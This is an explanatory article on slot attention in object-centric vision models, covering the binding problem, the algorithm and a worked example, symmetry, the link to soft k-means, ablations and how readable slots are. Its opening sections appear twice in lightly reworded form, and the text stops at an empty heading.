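# Slot attention: how latent slots compete to bind to objects, and whether this makes scene representations easier to inspect

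## Objects, features and the binding problem

Slot attention is a component for neural networks that process images. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. The module combines the many local descriptions that a vision network computes across an image into a handful of vectors, called slots, which compete for parts of the image. When this works, each slot represents one object, so one slot might represent a blue cube and another a metal sphere. The module belongs to object-centric learning, a branch of machine learning that aims to train networks to describe scenes object by object, usually without human-drawn outlines.

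Slots are appealing partly because they could make a scene representation easier to inspect. An ordinary vision network spreads its description of a scene over tens of thousands of numbers, and a person learns very little by looking at them. With one vector per object, a person could in principle pick out the vector for a cube and examine it. Some researchers think slots already help, others think the contents of a slot need further work before anyone can read them, and others think ordinary networks can do without slots.

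### From pixels to feature vectors

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first stage, the encoder, converts it into a coarser grid with one feature vector per small region, a list of numbers that describes what is there. A convolutional network does this by sliding small learned filters across the image, layer upon layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between patches over several layers. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a slot system for video, uses an encoder that turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 feature vectors of 384 numbers each, which is nearly 100,000 unlabelled numbers per frame.

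These vectors are distributed representations. Redness, for example, is a pattern across many of the 384 numbers, and each of those numbers also takes part in the patterns for shape, texture and everything else. One advantage of such codes is that an unfamiliar thing gets a code similar to those of familiar things that share its properties, so what the network has learned carries over. The disadvantage is that no single number means "red", so nobody can read the code by looking up an entry.

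### The red apple and the green pear

Distributed codes have a second difficulty when a scene contains more than one object. The features of each object must be bound, which means grouping them together and keeping them separate from the features of other objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) surveys this problem at length.

Suppose a code has four entries, for red, green, apple and pear, and a network represents a scene by adding up the codes of the objects in it. A red apple is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green pear is (0, 1, 0, 1), so together they give (1, 1, 1, 1). A green apple is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red pear is (1, 0, 0, 1), which also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the two scenes share one code, no later stage of the network can recover from it which fruit is red. This is known as the superposition catastrophe. Frank Rosenblatt,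 the inventor of the perceptron, described a simple form of it in 1961.

A network can avoid this ambiguity, but each way of doing so has a drawback. It could keep a separate set of entries for every object or every combination, so that "red apple" has its own entry. But then objects no longer share a common format. The redness of apples and the redness of pears become unrelated numbers, which makes the two fruits hard to compare. A network can also separate objects by location, as the encoder's grid already does. Patches on the apple have red in their vectors, patches on the pear have green, and these vectors have not yet been added together. But the apple may cover thirty patches, none of which represents the apple by itself, and when the apple moves, a different set of patches covers it. If a later stage averages the grid into a single vector for the whole image, the ambiguity may return.

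The four-entry code is a worst case, and I would not read it as a proof that ordinary networks must fail.

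## Objects, features and the binding problem

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, a component for neural networks that process images. It gathers the local descriptions that a vision network computes across an image into a few vectors, called slots, which compete for parts of the image. When this works, each slot represents one object, so one slot might represent a blue cube and another a metal sphere. Slot attention belongs to object-centric learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to train networks to describe scenes object by object, usually without human-drawn outlines to learn from.

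Slots are appealing partly because they could make scene representations easier to inspect. An ordinary vision network spreads its description of a scene over tens of thousands of numbers, and a person learns very little by looking at them. With one vector per object, a person could in principle examine the vector for a single object, such as a cube. Some researchers think slots already help, some think the contents of a slot need further work before anyone can read them, and others think ordinary networks don't need slots.

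### From pixels to feature vectors

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first stage, the encoder, converts it into a coarser grid of feature vectors, each a list of numbers that describes one small region of the image. A convolutional network does this by sliding small learned filters across the image in successive layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between patches over several layers. For example, *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a slot system for video, uses an encoder that turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 feature vectors of 384 numbers each, or nearly 100,000 unlabelled numbers per frame.

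These vectors are distributed representations. Redness is a pattern across many of the 384 numbers, and each of those numbers also contributes to the patterns for shape, texture and other properties. This helps the network generalize, because an unfamiliar thing gets a code similar to those of familiar things that share its properties. However, nobody can tell whether something is red by looking up a single number in its code.

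### The red apple and the green pear

Scenes with more than one object pose a further difficulty for distributed codes, known as the binding problem. Binding means grouping the features that belong to one object and keeping them separate from the features of other objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) surveys the problem at length.

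Their example uses a code with four entries, for red, green, apple and pear, and represents a scene by adding up the codes of the things in it. A red apple is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green pear is (0, 1, 0, 1), so the two together give (1, 1, 1, 1). A green apple is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red pear is (1, 0, 0, 1), which also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). Because both scenes have the same code, no later stage of the network can determine from it which fruit is red. This problem is known as the superposition catastrophe. Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, pointed out a simple form of it in 1961.

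A network can avoid this ambiguity in several ways, but each has a drawback. It could keep a separate set of entries for every object, or an entry for every combination, such as "red apple". But objects would then lose their common format. The redness of apples and the redness of pears would be unrelated numbers, making the two fruits hard to compare. A network can also separate objects by location, as the encoder's grid already does. Patches on the apple have red in their vectors, patches on the pear have green, and the vectors remain separate. But the apple may cover thirty patches, none of which represents the whole apple, and when the apple moves, it covers a different set of patches. If a later stage then averages the grid into a single vector for the whole image, the ambiguity may return.

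The four-entry code is a worst case and does not prove that trained networks must fail. Greff and colleagues acknowledge proposals by which a plain network could in principle avoid the catastrophe, though they doubt that any of these meets all the requirements at once. The case against slots also rests partly on signs that vision transformers do some binding on their own.

The survey splits the binding problem into three parts. Segregation means dividing raw input into meaningful entities. Representation means keeping the information about each entity separate, in a format that all entities share. Composition means using those entities to build new inferences, predictions and behaviour. Slot attention mainly addresses segregation and representation.

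A similar idea appeared in psychology in 1992, when Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs described "object files", temporary mental records that each collect what a person knows about one object and stay with it as it moves or changes. Locatello and colleagues liken slots to object files because all slots use the same format and any slot can hold any object. But if the slots start out identical, the model needs a way to determine which slot will hold which object.

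### Softmax and attention

When a network has to share something out, it usually does so with a softmax. This function turns any list of scores, $s_1$ to $s_n$, into positive weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If one score rises, the other two weights fall, because the weights always sum to 1.

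Attention retrieves information by taking a weighted average. It starts from a query, a vector that encodes what to look for. Each item, such as an image patch, has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. The network multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and sums the products, which gives a high score when the two match. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. Queries, keys and values come from learned transformations, so training determines what counts as a match.

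In a standard transformer, the softmax runs over the patches. Each query divides its attention among them, and two queries can concentrate on the same patch. Slot attention runs the softmax over the slots instead, so the slots compete for a share of each patch.

### Learning objects by rebuilding the image

An autoencoder provides a training signal for learning good codes without labels. Its encoder compresses the input into a small code, its decoder rebuilds the input from that code, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The code is a bottleneck because all the information the decoder uses about the image must pass through it. A common variant, the variational autoencoder (VAE), treats the code as a probability distribution and penalises unnecessary information in it.

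Several models before slot attention gave the autoencoder one code per object. AIR, which Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016) presented in *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, finds one object per step, encodes its position and appearance, and stops when it predicts that none are left. MONet, by Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), masks off one region per step from the part of the image not yet explained, and runs a VAE separately on each region. IODINE, which Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, refines all its object vectors together. In each round, it decodes them into an image, compares that with the original, and computes how each vector should change. Every round needs a forward and a backward pass through the decoder, and training has to store the intermediate results of every round for every object.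 *GENESIS* (2019), which describes a competing model, said this takes a lot of computation and memory. Locatello and colleagues report that training IODINE on simple rendered scenes took about a week on eight graphics processors, while slot attention took about 24 hours on the same kind and number. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) presented a model that ran about ten times faster than IODINE and at roughly the speed of slot attention. Of the three earlier models, IODINE is the one most fairly called slow. Greff and colleagues call MONet the lighter method, and AIR was fast by the standards of 2016, although both work through a scene one piece at a time, so a crowded scene takes more steps.

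The IODINE experiments also include an early use of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property out of a network's internal vectors. Greff and colleagues froze the trained model, used its masks to match each vector to a true object, and trained a single-layer network that predicted the object's colour, shape, size and position from the vector with high accuracy. They repeated the test with a VAE that encoded the whole scene in one vector. Since nothing in that vector marks one object as the first, they had to impose an artificial order on the objects, and the predictions were much worse. They concluded that the vector contained the information, but in a far less usable form. Part of the gap may come from the artificial order, which makes the task harder. Even so, the result suggests a milder version of the binding problem, in which the vector retains the facts about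 each object but a simple classifier cannot extract them well. A probe can show that a property is recoverable, but not whether the rest of the model uses it.

### Scoring the match between slots and objects

To check whether slots correspond to objects, researchers compare the masks that a model produces with true object masks. Three scores dominate.

The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, measures how often the true and predicted masks agree on whether two pixels belong together. It is corrected for chance, so random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. FG-ARI is the same measure computed on foreground pixels only, and many papers, including the original one on slot attention, report it as "ARI". Mean best overlap, or mBO, matches each true object with the predicted mask that overlaps it most, then averages the overlap over all the true objects. Overlap here is the area two masks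 share divided by the total area they cover. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes this object-level mBO from a version that uses semantic classes as the true masks, where two dogs count as one region.

Each score has a blind spot. Take an image of 100 pixels, with two objects of five pixels each and 90 pixels of background, and three bad predictions:

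| Prediction | ARI | FG-ARI | mBO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background correct, both objects merged into one mask | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One mask per object, each also covering half the background | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both objects exact, background cut into 18 pieces | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

The first prediction fails to tell the objects apart, yet its ARI is nearly perfect because most of the pixel pairs come from the background. *xMOD* (2025) makes the related criticism that such scores favour models that get large objects right. The second prediction's masks are nine-tenths background, but this does not affect FG-ARI. In the third, mBO is perfect even though 18 of the 20 masks cover only fragments of background, because only the best mask for each object counts.

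A high FG-ARI on its own is weak evidence that slots have found objects. Tran and colleagues constructed a prediction with the background broken into fragments, and it scored 0.96 on FG-ARI and 0.77 on mBO, ahead of their own model's output at 0.72 and 0.59. Only ARI was lower, at 0.31 against 0.92. *SPOT* (2023) reports that on Pascal, a collection of photographs that often show only one or two objects, a single mask over the entire image reached an FG-ARI of 49.9 out of 100, higher than any trained model in the comparison, with an mBO of 19.1. When a photograph has only one labelled object, there is nothing to separate, so a single mask gets a perfect FG-ARI.

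### What it takes to be inspectable

All three scores concern masks, and a mask is only an outline. It shows where a slot's object is and nothing about what the slot's vector contains. For a slot, or any other unit inside a network, to be inspectable, a person should be able to do four things:

1. tell which part of the scene the unit stands for;
2. read the properties of that part from the unit;
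3. trust that the unit holds nothing else;
4. trace the model's output to it.

A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that a slot has a crisp mask around the apple, and that a probe decodes "red" from its vector. The slot passes the first two tests but may still carry information about the pear, in which case editing or deleting it changes more than the apple. This third test is the hardest to settle, because one probe may fail to detect information about the pear that another could decode. The fourth test requires altering the slot and checking whether the model's answer changes, because a model that correctly answers "red" when asked about the apple may have used another slot, or the fact that most apples in its training data were red.

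Locatello and colleagues recommend inspecting the attention masks to check whether slots have specialised in unwanted ways, but they add that more work is needed to establish how useful attention weights are for explaining a network's predictions.

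## How slots compete for parts of an image

The procedure that fills the slots produces attention masks as a by-product. Locatello and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1, a few lines of pseudocode that take a set of $N$ feature vectors and return $K$ slots. They ran many of their experiments on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. For scenes with at most six objects, $N$ was 16,384 (one vector for each position in a 128 by 128 grid), $K$ was 7, and each slot held 64 numbers.

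### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm starts by drawing each slot separately at random from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose mean and spread are adjusted during training. The slots therefore start out different from one another, but their starting values do not depend on the image. The algorithm also applies layer normalisation to the feature vectors, shifting and rescaling the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread. It does this only once because the feature vectors stay the same throughout.

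Then the rounds begin. Each round keeps a copy of the current slots, normalises them, and turns each slot into a query with a learned linear map $q$. Two other learned maps, $k$ and $v$, turn each feature vector into a key and a value. The algorithm scores every patch against every slot and applies a softmax, which is equation 1 of the original paper:

$$M_{i,j} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \text{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(M_{i,j})}{\exp(M_{i,1}) + \dots + \exp(M_{i,K})}$$

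Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of patch $i$, $s_j$ is slot $j$, and $D$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ stops the scores from growing with $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so one slot's share of a patch can grow only if other slots' shares shrink, and no patch can go unassigned. Slot $j$'s shares of the patches, laid out over the image, form its attention mask.

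Next, each slot collects content from the patches it has won. This is equation 2:

$$\text{updates} = W^{T} \cdot v(\text{inputs}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \text{attn}_{l,j}}$$

This second normalisation divides a slot's shares by their total over all patches, so the update is a weighted mean of the values. A slot that holds five patches and a slot that holds five hundred get updates of the same scale. The division also magnifies small shares. Suppose a slot has lost everywhere and keeps a share of 0.002 in some patches and 0.001 in others. It gets the same update as a slot with shares of 0.2 and 0.1 in those patches. A slot without an object of its own still fills up with something, so a person who inspects it will not find it blank. (The algorithm adds a tiny constant to every share first, which avoids dividing by almost zero.)

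A small network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines the update with the saved copy of the slot, calculating how much of the old value to keep for each of the 64 numbers. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, suggest that the GRU works like an adjustable step size, although they did not test this. A second small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then computes a correction and adds it to the slot. All slots share the same GRU and MLP. After three rounds, the algorithm returns the slots.

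The method has changed little since 2020. *NIMIS* (2026) describes a system that separates the components of a chemical mixture using its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. The system still draws its initial slots from a shared Gaussian, applies a softmax over slots, and updates the slots with a GRU and an MLP. Its inputs are peaks in the spectrum instead of image patches, and it runs five rounds instead of three. It also omits the second normalisation, so each slot receives a weighted sum of the values rather than a weighted mean.

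### A worked example

Suppose an image has four patches and two objects. The two patches on the first object have the feature vector (2, 0), and the two on the second have (0, 2). Slot 1 starts at (0.8, 0.2) and slot 2 at (0.6, 0.4), so both are closer to the first object's vector. To keep the arithmetic short, the queries, keys and values equal the vectors they come from, the vectors are not normalised, there is no division by $\sqrt{D}$, and the weighted mean replaces the slot directly.

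In the first round, a patch on the first object scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 with slot 1 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 with slot 2. The softmax over slots gives slot 1 a share of

$$\frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6} + e^{1.2}} = \frac{4.95}{4.95 + 3.32} \approx 0.60$$

and slot 2 the remaining 0.40. A patch on the second object scores 0.4 with slot 1 and 0.8 with slot 2, which reverses the shares. Slot 1 now has shares of 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, which add up to 2. Its weighted mean is

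$$\frac{0.60\,(2,0) + 0.60\,(2,0) + 0.40\,(0,2) + 0.40\,(0,2)}{2} = (1.20,\ 0.80)$$

and slot 2 becomes (0.80, 1.20). It leaned towards the first object at the start, and after one round it leans towards the second.

The second round repeats this with the new slots. A patch on the first object scores 2.40 with slot 1 and 1.60 with slot 2, so slot 1's share rises to 0.69, and the slots move to (1.38, 0.62) and (0.62, 1.38). In the third round, the share rises to 0.82 and the slots move to (1.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 1.64). In the fourth, the share rises to 0.93 and the slots move to (1.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 1.85).

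A standard transformer instead runs the softmax over the patches. Slot 2's scores of 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8 then become weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. With 0.60 of its weight on the first object, slot 2 moves to (1.20, 0.80). Slot 1 has 0.77 of its weight on that object and moves to (1.54, 0.46). The table gives the fraction of each slot's weight that falls on the first object.

| Round | Slot 1, softmax over slots | Slot 2, softmax over slots | Slot 1, softmax over patches | Slot 2, softmax over patches |
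| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Without competition, both slots end up on the first object and neither represents the second, because both match the first object better. With competition, a patch's shares depend only on the difference between how well the two slots match it. Slot 2 matches the first object less well than slot 1 does, and this difference is enough to move slot 2 to the second object.

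In the same example, competition fails if both slots start at (0.7, 0.3). Every share is then 0.50, and both slots move to (1, 1) and stay there, each holding the average of the two objects. Near a tie, each round here roughly doubles slot 1's lead, so a share of 0.501 grows to only about 0.508 after three more rounds. With shorter feature vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are so close together that the lead shrinks every round, and the slots drift into a tie even from different starting points. In the full module, the learned maps $q$ and $k$ can sharpen the competition by stretching the vectors.

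### Why any slot can hold any object

Slot attention treats both the patches and the slots as sets, with no first or last member. Locatello and colleagues state this as Proposition 1. If $\pi_i$ is any reordering of the input vectors and $\pi_s$ any reordering of the starting slots, then

$$\text{SlotAttention}(\pi_i \cdot \text{inputs},\ \pi_s \cdot \text{slots}) = \pi_s \cdot \text{SlotAttention}(\text{inputs},\ \text{slots})$$

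Shuffling the patches doesn't change the output, a property called permutation invariance. Shuffling the starting slots only reorders the output slots in the same way, which is called permutation equivariance. Both properties can be proved from the steps of the algorithm, because the learned maps, the GRU and the MLP process every patch or slot in the same way, and the only operations that combine several patches or slots are sums, which don't depend on order.

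Because of this invariance, the module has no information about where a patch lies unless the patch's feature vector contains it. Locatello and colleagues therefore add a position code to each feature vector, computed from the patch's distances to the four edges of the grid. Without this code, the model predicted properties such as colour and shape just as well, but it located objects less accurately and its masks matched the objects much less closely.

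The slots are exchangeable because of equivariance and because they all draw their starting values from the same Gaussian. Every slot is therefore equally likely to end up with any given object. With equivariance alone, slots with different fixed starting points could still take on different roles. Since no parameter belongs to a particular slot, a user can also change the number of slots without retraining. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then used eleven slots for scenes of up to ten.

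A person inspecting the model therefore can't tell from a slot's number what the slot holds. Slot 3 may hold the cube in one run and the background in the next. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that fills its slots afresh for every frame of a video with one that carries slots over from one frame to the next. Scored frame by frame, their masks were about equally good, with an ARI of 41.7 for the first model and 41.9 for the second. Scored over whole videos, where an object has to keep its slot, the first model's ARI was 12.1, against 32.1 for the second, because the first model kept moving objects between slots.

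Capsule networks, an earlier attempt to give each visual entity its own group of numbers, lack this symmetry. The version closest to slot attention is in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020). Its higher-level capsules also compete through a softmax for the output of lower-level ones. But each pair of a lower and a higher capsule has its own learned matrix, so a higher capsule specialises in one kind of content, and in the last layer each capsule stands for one class. The different matrices also remove the need for a random start. Tsai and colleagues set all higher capsules to zero at first, and the matrices make them diverge, whereas slots that all started at zero would stay identical.

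*Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a general weakness of equivariance. An equivariant module must give identical slots identical results, and because the module is continuous, it also gives similar slots similar results. Random starting values help, but slots can still become alike later. In a video with two objects and five slots, the three spare slots may end up nearly the same. If two new objects then appear, all three may move to the same one or hold a mixture of both. Zhang and colleagues add a little noise to the matching scores and then adjust the scores so that each patch goes more decisively to one slot. With this change, the slots no longer need a random start.

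Another option is to learn a separate starting point for each slot. Locatello and colleagues (2020) tried a milder form of this, with a separate Gaussian per slot. It helped slightly when they trained the model with labels to list the properties of every object, but hurt when the model had to discover objects without labels. It also prevents adding slots without retraining. Jia, Liu and Huang (2022), in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization*, made learned starting vectors work without labels by changing the training method. They run the usual rounds without computing gradients, run one more round with gradients, and pass the gradient from that last round directly to the starting vectors. Their model outperformed earlier ones on several sets of synthetic and real images. The 2020 result therefore seems to reflect a training difficulty more than a flaw in learned starting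 points. Learned starting points could also make slots easier to inspect, since a slot that always starts from the same vector may come to favour one kind of content, and its number would then indicate what it is likely to contain.

Locatello and colleagues also replaced the whole module with a plain network that outputs its slots in a fixed order. This network scored 19.8 out of 100 at listing object properties, with position ignored, while slot attention scored 94.3. But the network lacks competition and repeated rounds as well as exchangeable slots, so the gap does not measure how much exchangeability contributes.

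### Slot attention as soft clustering

The worked example closely resembles k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups. K-means places a few centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Soft k-means lets a point belong partly to several centres. For a point $x_i$ and centres $s_1$ to $s_K$, the share of centre $j$ is

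$$w_{i,j} = \frac{e^{-\beta \lVert s_j - x_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\beta \lVert s_l - x_i \rVert^2}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the nearest centre wins. Each centre then moves to the weighted mean of the points, exactly as in equation 2.

The only difference from the simplified module in the worked example lies in how the two methods measure similarity. The squared distance expands to $\lVert s_j \rVert^2 - 2\, s_j \cdot x_i + \lVert x_i \rVert^2$. The last term is the same for every centre, so it cancels in the softmax, which leaves

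$$w_{i,j} \propto e^{\,2\beta\, s_j \cdot x_i \;-\; \beta \lVert s_j \rVert^2}$$

The first part of the exponent is the dot product that slot attention uses. The second part penalises long centres, which slot attention does not do. If all slots have the same length, the penalty is the same for each and also cancels. In the worked example, the slots are mirror images of each other after the first update, so from the second round on the computation is exactly soft k-means with $\beta$ equal to one half. In the full module, layer normalisation keeps the slots at similar lengths before the comparison, although a learned rescaling can still make their lengths differ.

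Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, argue that clustering on a sphere is a better comparison than ordinary k-means, because only a vector's direction counts on a sphere. Zhang and colleagues relate the module to optimal transport, the problem of matching two sets with the smallest total mismatch. One fast method for this alternately rescales each patch's shares and each slot's shares to fixed totals, until both sets of totals are correct. Equations 1 and 2 amount to one pass of that method.

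To test how well plain clustering separates objects, Locatello and colleagues removed the GRU, the layer normalisation and the maps $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the slot attention module. This left soft k-means with a dot product as the similarity measure, and they trained the rest of the model as before. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, FG-ARI fell from 98.8 to 75.5 out of 100. The model therefore kept most of its grouping ability without the module's learned parts, though the encoder could still learn feature vectors that are easy to cluster. Joy and colleagues later found that a similar simplified version performs almost as well as the full module on photographs when its features come from a large pretrained encoder.

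A slot that acts as a cluster centre records the average of a group but not how widely the group spreads around it, so two groups with the same average get the same centre. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) replaces k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates a centre, a spread and a size for each group. Each slot contains both the centre and the spread. In a system that rebuilds images from slots, this improved the predictions of the image code on all six image collections tested. Researchers can also use the estimated size of a group to identify empty slots, which a standard slot vector does not directly reveal.

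### What happens when parts are removed

Locatello and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a model at a time, on two tasks. In object discovery, the model rebuilds images without labels. In property prediction, it learns from labels to list each object's properties. The evaluation sets had only 320 and 500 images, so these results are better evidence for large effects than for small ones.

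When Locatello and colleagues ran the softmax over the patches instead of the slots, performance on both tasks dropped significantly, as the worked example would suggest. *Towards Self-Supervised Learning of Global and Object-Centric Representations* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2022) confirmed on CLEVR that competition is important for discovering objects. In *Inverted-Attention Transformers Can Learn Object Representations*, Wu, Greff and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to a standard transformer that would match slot attention on seven image and video datasets. Inverting the attention so that it normalises over the slots was enough to compete with slot attention in several domains. These results are strong evidence that competition is essential and that the exact form of the update matters less.

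However, competition for patches separates objects only if different objects occupy different patches. Houba (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, studied signals in which every piece contains all the sources, such as sound mixtures. A slot that loses one piece to another slot moves to a different piece, but the loudest source is there too. On mixtures of real sounds, two or more active slots peaked at the same piece of the input in 29% of cases. Filling the slots one after another, and giving less weight to parts of the input that earlier slots had used, cut the figure to 5%. Filling them one after another without this reweighting raised it to 93%. Scenes of opaque objects mostly avoid the problem, but scenes with reflections or glass would be more like the sound mixtures.

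Replacing the weighted mean with a weighted sum also made results significantly worse in the 2020 experiments. Adding layer normalisation after the sum restored most of the performance, which suggests that the scale of the updates caused the problem. With 16,384 patches, a plain sum can be thousands of times larger than a mean. Krimmel and colleagues support this explanation. They divided the sum by the fixed number of patches and found that it often did better than the mean, especially with more slots than in training. They trained with seven slots on rendered scenes of up to six household objects, then tested with 24 slots on scenes of up to 23 objects. FG-ARI was 0.80 with the scaled sum and 0.74 with the mean.

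Krimmel and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in the weighted mean. They prove that no general formula can recover from it how much of the image is assigned to a slot, whereas the scaled sum almost always preserves this information. The mean was more reliable in one set of CLEVR experiments, where two of five training runs with the scaled sum divided the image into spatial regions instead of objects, and none of the runs with the mean did. Krimmel and colleagues left the failed runs out of their averages. The 2020 ablation therefore shows that the scale of the update needs to be controlled, but not that the mean is the best way to do it.

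Updating the slots with a GRU worked noticeably better than using the weighted mean as the new slot. The MLP mattered less. It may have helped object discovery slightly, but may have slowed learning in property prediction.

Locatello and colleagues found that training with more than one round clearly helped. After the first round, a mask often covers parts of several objects, and by the second the slots have begun to specialise. Training with more than three rounds slowed learning, so performance was lower after the same number of training steps. But a model trained with three rounds generally improved when it ran more rounds at test time, especially on crowded scenes.

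Chang, Griffiths and Levine (2022), in *Object Representations as Fixed Points*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They observed that the slots change less with each round and approach a fixed point, a state that another round would leave almost unchanged. No theorem guarantees this convergence, but it would explain why extra rounds help at test time. Training is difficult because calculating corrections backwards through every round becomes unstable. Chang and colleagues instead run all the rounds forward and calculate corrections through only the last one. On a version of CLEVR with mirrors, this reduced the error of the rebuilt images from 67.0 to 10.7. Training the ordinary module with one round was also stable, but its error was twice that of their method with seven rounds.

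Later work suggests that the module needs several rounds mainly because its slots start without any information about the image. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) calls this a cold start. When the slots start at random, the early rounds have to find the objects before the later ones can refine the grouping. Li and colleagues tested the idea by starting the slots at places where neighbouring feature vectors resemble one another but differ from the image as a whole. These places tend to be the centres of objects. On real videos, this method reached an ARI of 34.6 with one round per frame, compared with 32.1 for the usual three rounds on the first frame and two on each later one. *Simplified priors for Object-Centric Learning* (2024) also avoids repeated rounds. It combines ordinary convolution and pooling layers with a simplified slot attention layer, and reports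 results that match or beat various other methods on standard benchmarks.

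## What turns clusters into objects

The task that the whole network trains on determines whether slot attention groups patches by object, colour or location. The clustering procedure itself doesn't refer to objects, and Locatello and colleagues list as a limitation that slot attention "does not know about objects per-se". Each training step makes small corrections throughout the network, including the encoder and the maps $q$, $k$ and $v$, to reduce the error in its output. Over many steps, patches come to have similar vectors if putting them in one slot reduces that error. Whether slots pick out objects therefore depends largely on the decoder that follows them and the target it is trained to match.

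### Rebuilding an image slot by slot

For object discovery, the 2020 model uses a spatial broadcast decoder, which turns each slot into a picture of its own. In the CLEVR version, the decoder copies a slot's 64 numbers into every cell of an 8 by 8 grid and adds a position code, without which all the cells would be identical. Six convolutional layers then enlarge the grid to 128 by 128 and output four numbers per pixel. Three of them are a colour, $c_{p,j}$ for pixel $p$ and slot $j$. The fourth is a score, $\alpha_{p,j}$, for how strongly the pixel belongs to the slot. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into decoder masks, and the rebuilt pixel is the average colour under those masks:

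$$\hat{x}_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_{p,j}\, c_{p,j}, \qquad m_{p,j} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{p,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{\alpha_{p,l}}}$$

Training minimises the mean squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the original ones.

The decoder processes each slot separately, so it can't use slot 2 while decoding slot 1. Suppose slot 1 covers half of a cube and half of a sphere, and slot 2 covers the other halves. Both slots then need to store two colours, two shapes and two positions. If each slot covers one whole object instead, it stores only one of each. This difference favours one object per slot as long as each object looks much the same all over and its appearance doesn't depend on its neighbours. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) describes models of this type as grouping visual patterns that repeat independently across a dataset.

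The decoder mask can differ a lot from the attention mask. When Zhang and colleagues made the competition between slots more decisive, each slot attended to only a small region inside its object, but the decoder rebuilt the whole object from it. Someone who looked only at the attention masks would underestimate what those slots represent.

### Listing objects from labels

Slot attention can also be trained to predict object labels instead of reconstructing the image. In property prediction, a small network uses each slot to predict an object's position, size, material, shape and colour, plus a score for whether the slot holds an object. The labels and slots are both in arbitrary order, and ten of each can be paired in about 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total error without trying them all.

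Suppose slot 1's prediction has an error of 0.1 against the cube's label and 0.2 against the sphere's, while slot 2's errors are 0.3 and 0.9. Pairing slot 1 with the cube, its better match, leaves slot 2 with the sphere, for a total error of 1.0. The opposite pairing has a total error of 0.5, so the algorithm chooses it. Training then moves each slot's prediction towards its paired label.

Each label in this training describes one object, so a slot that mixes two objects matches neither label well. The training uses no masks, yet the attention masks roughly followed the objects, with an ARI of 78.0 out of 100 on CLEVR scenes of up to ten objects.

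The training error also affects which details the slots retain. Slot attention scored 94.3 out of 100 at listing objects when position did not count. The score fell to 56.0 when the predicted position had to be within 0.5 units of the true one, on axes running from −3 to 3, and to 10.8 when it had to be within 0.25. Giving position more weight in the training error improved scores under strict distance limits but could make the other properties less accurate.

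### The 2020 results and failures

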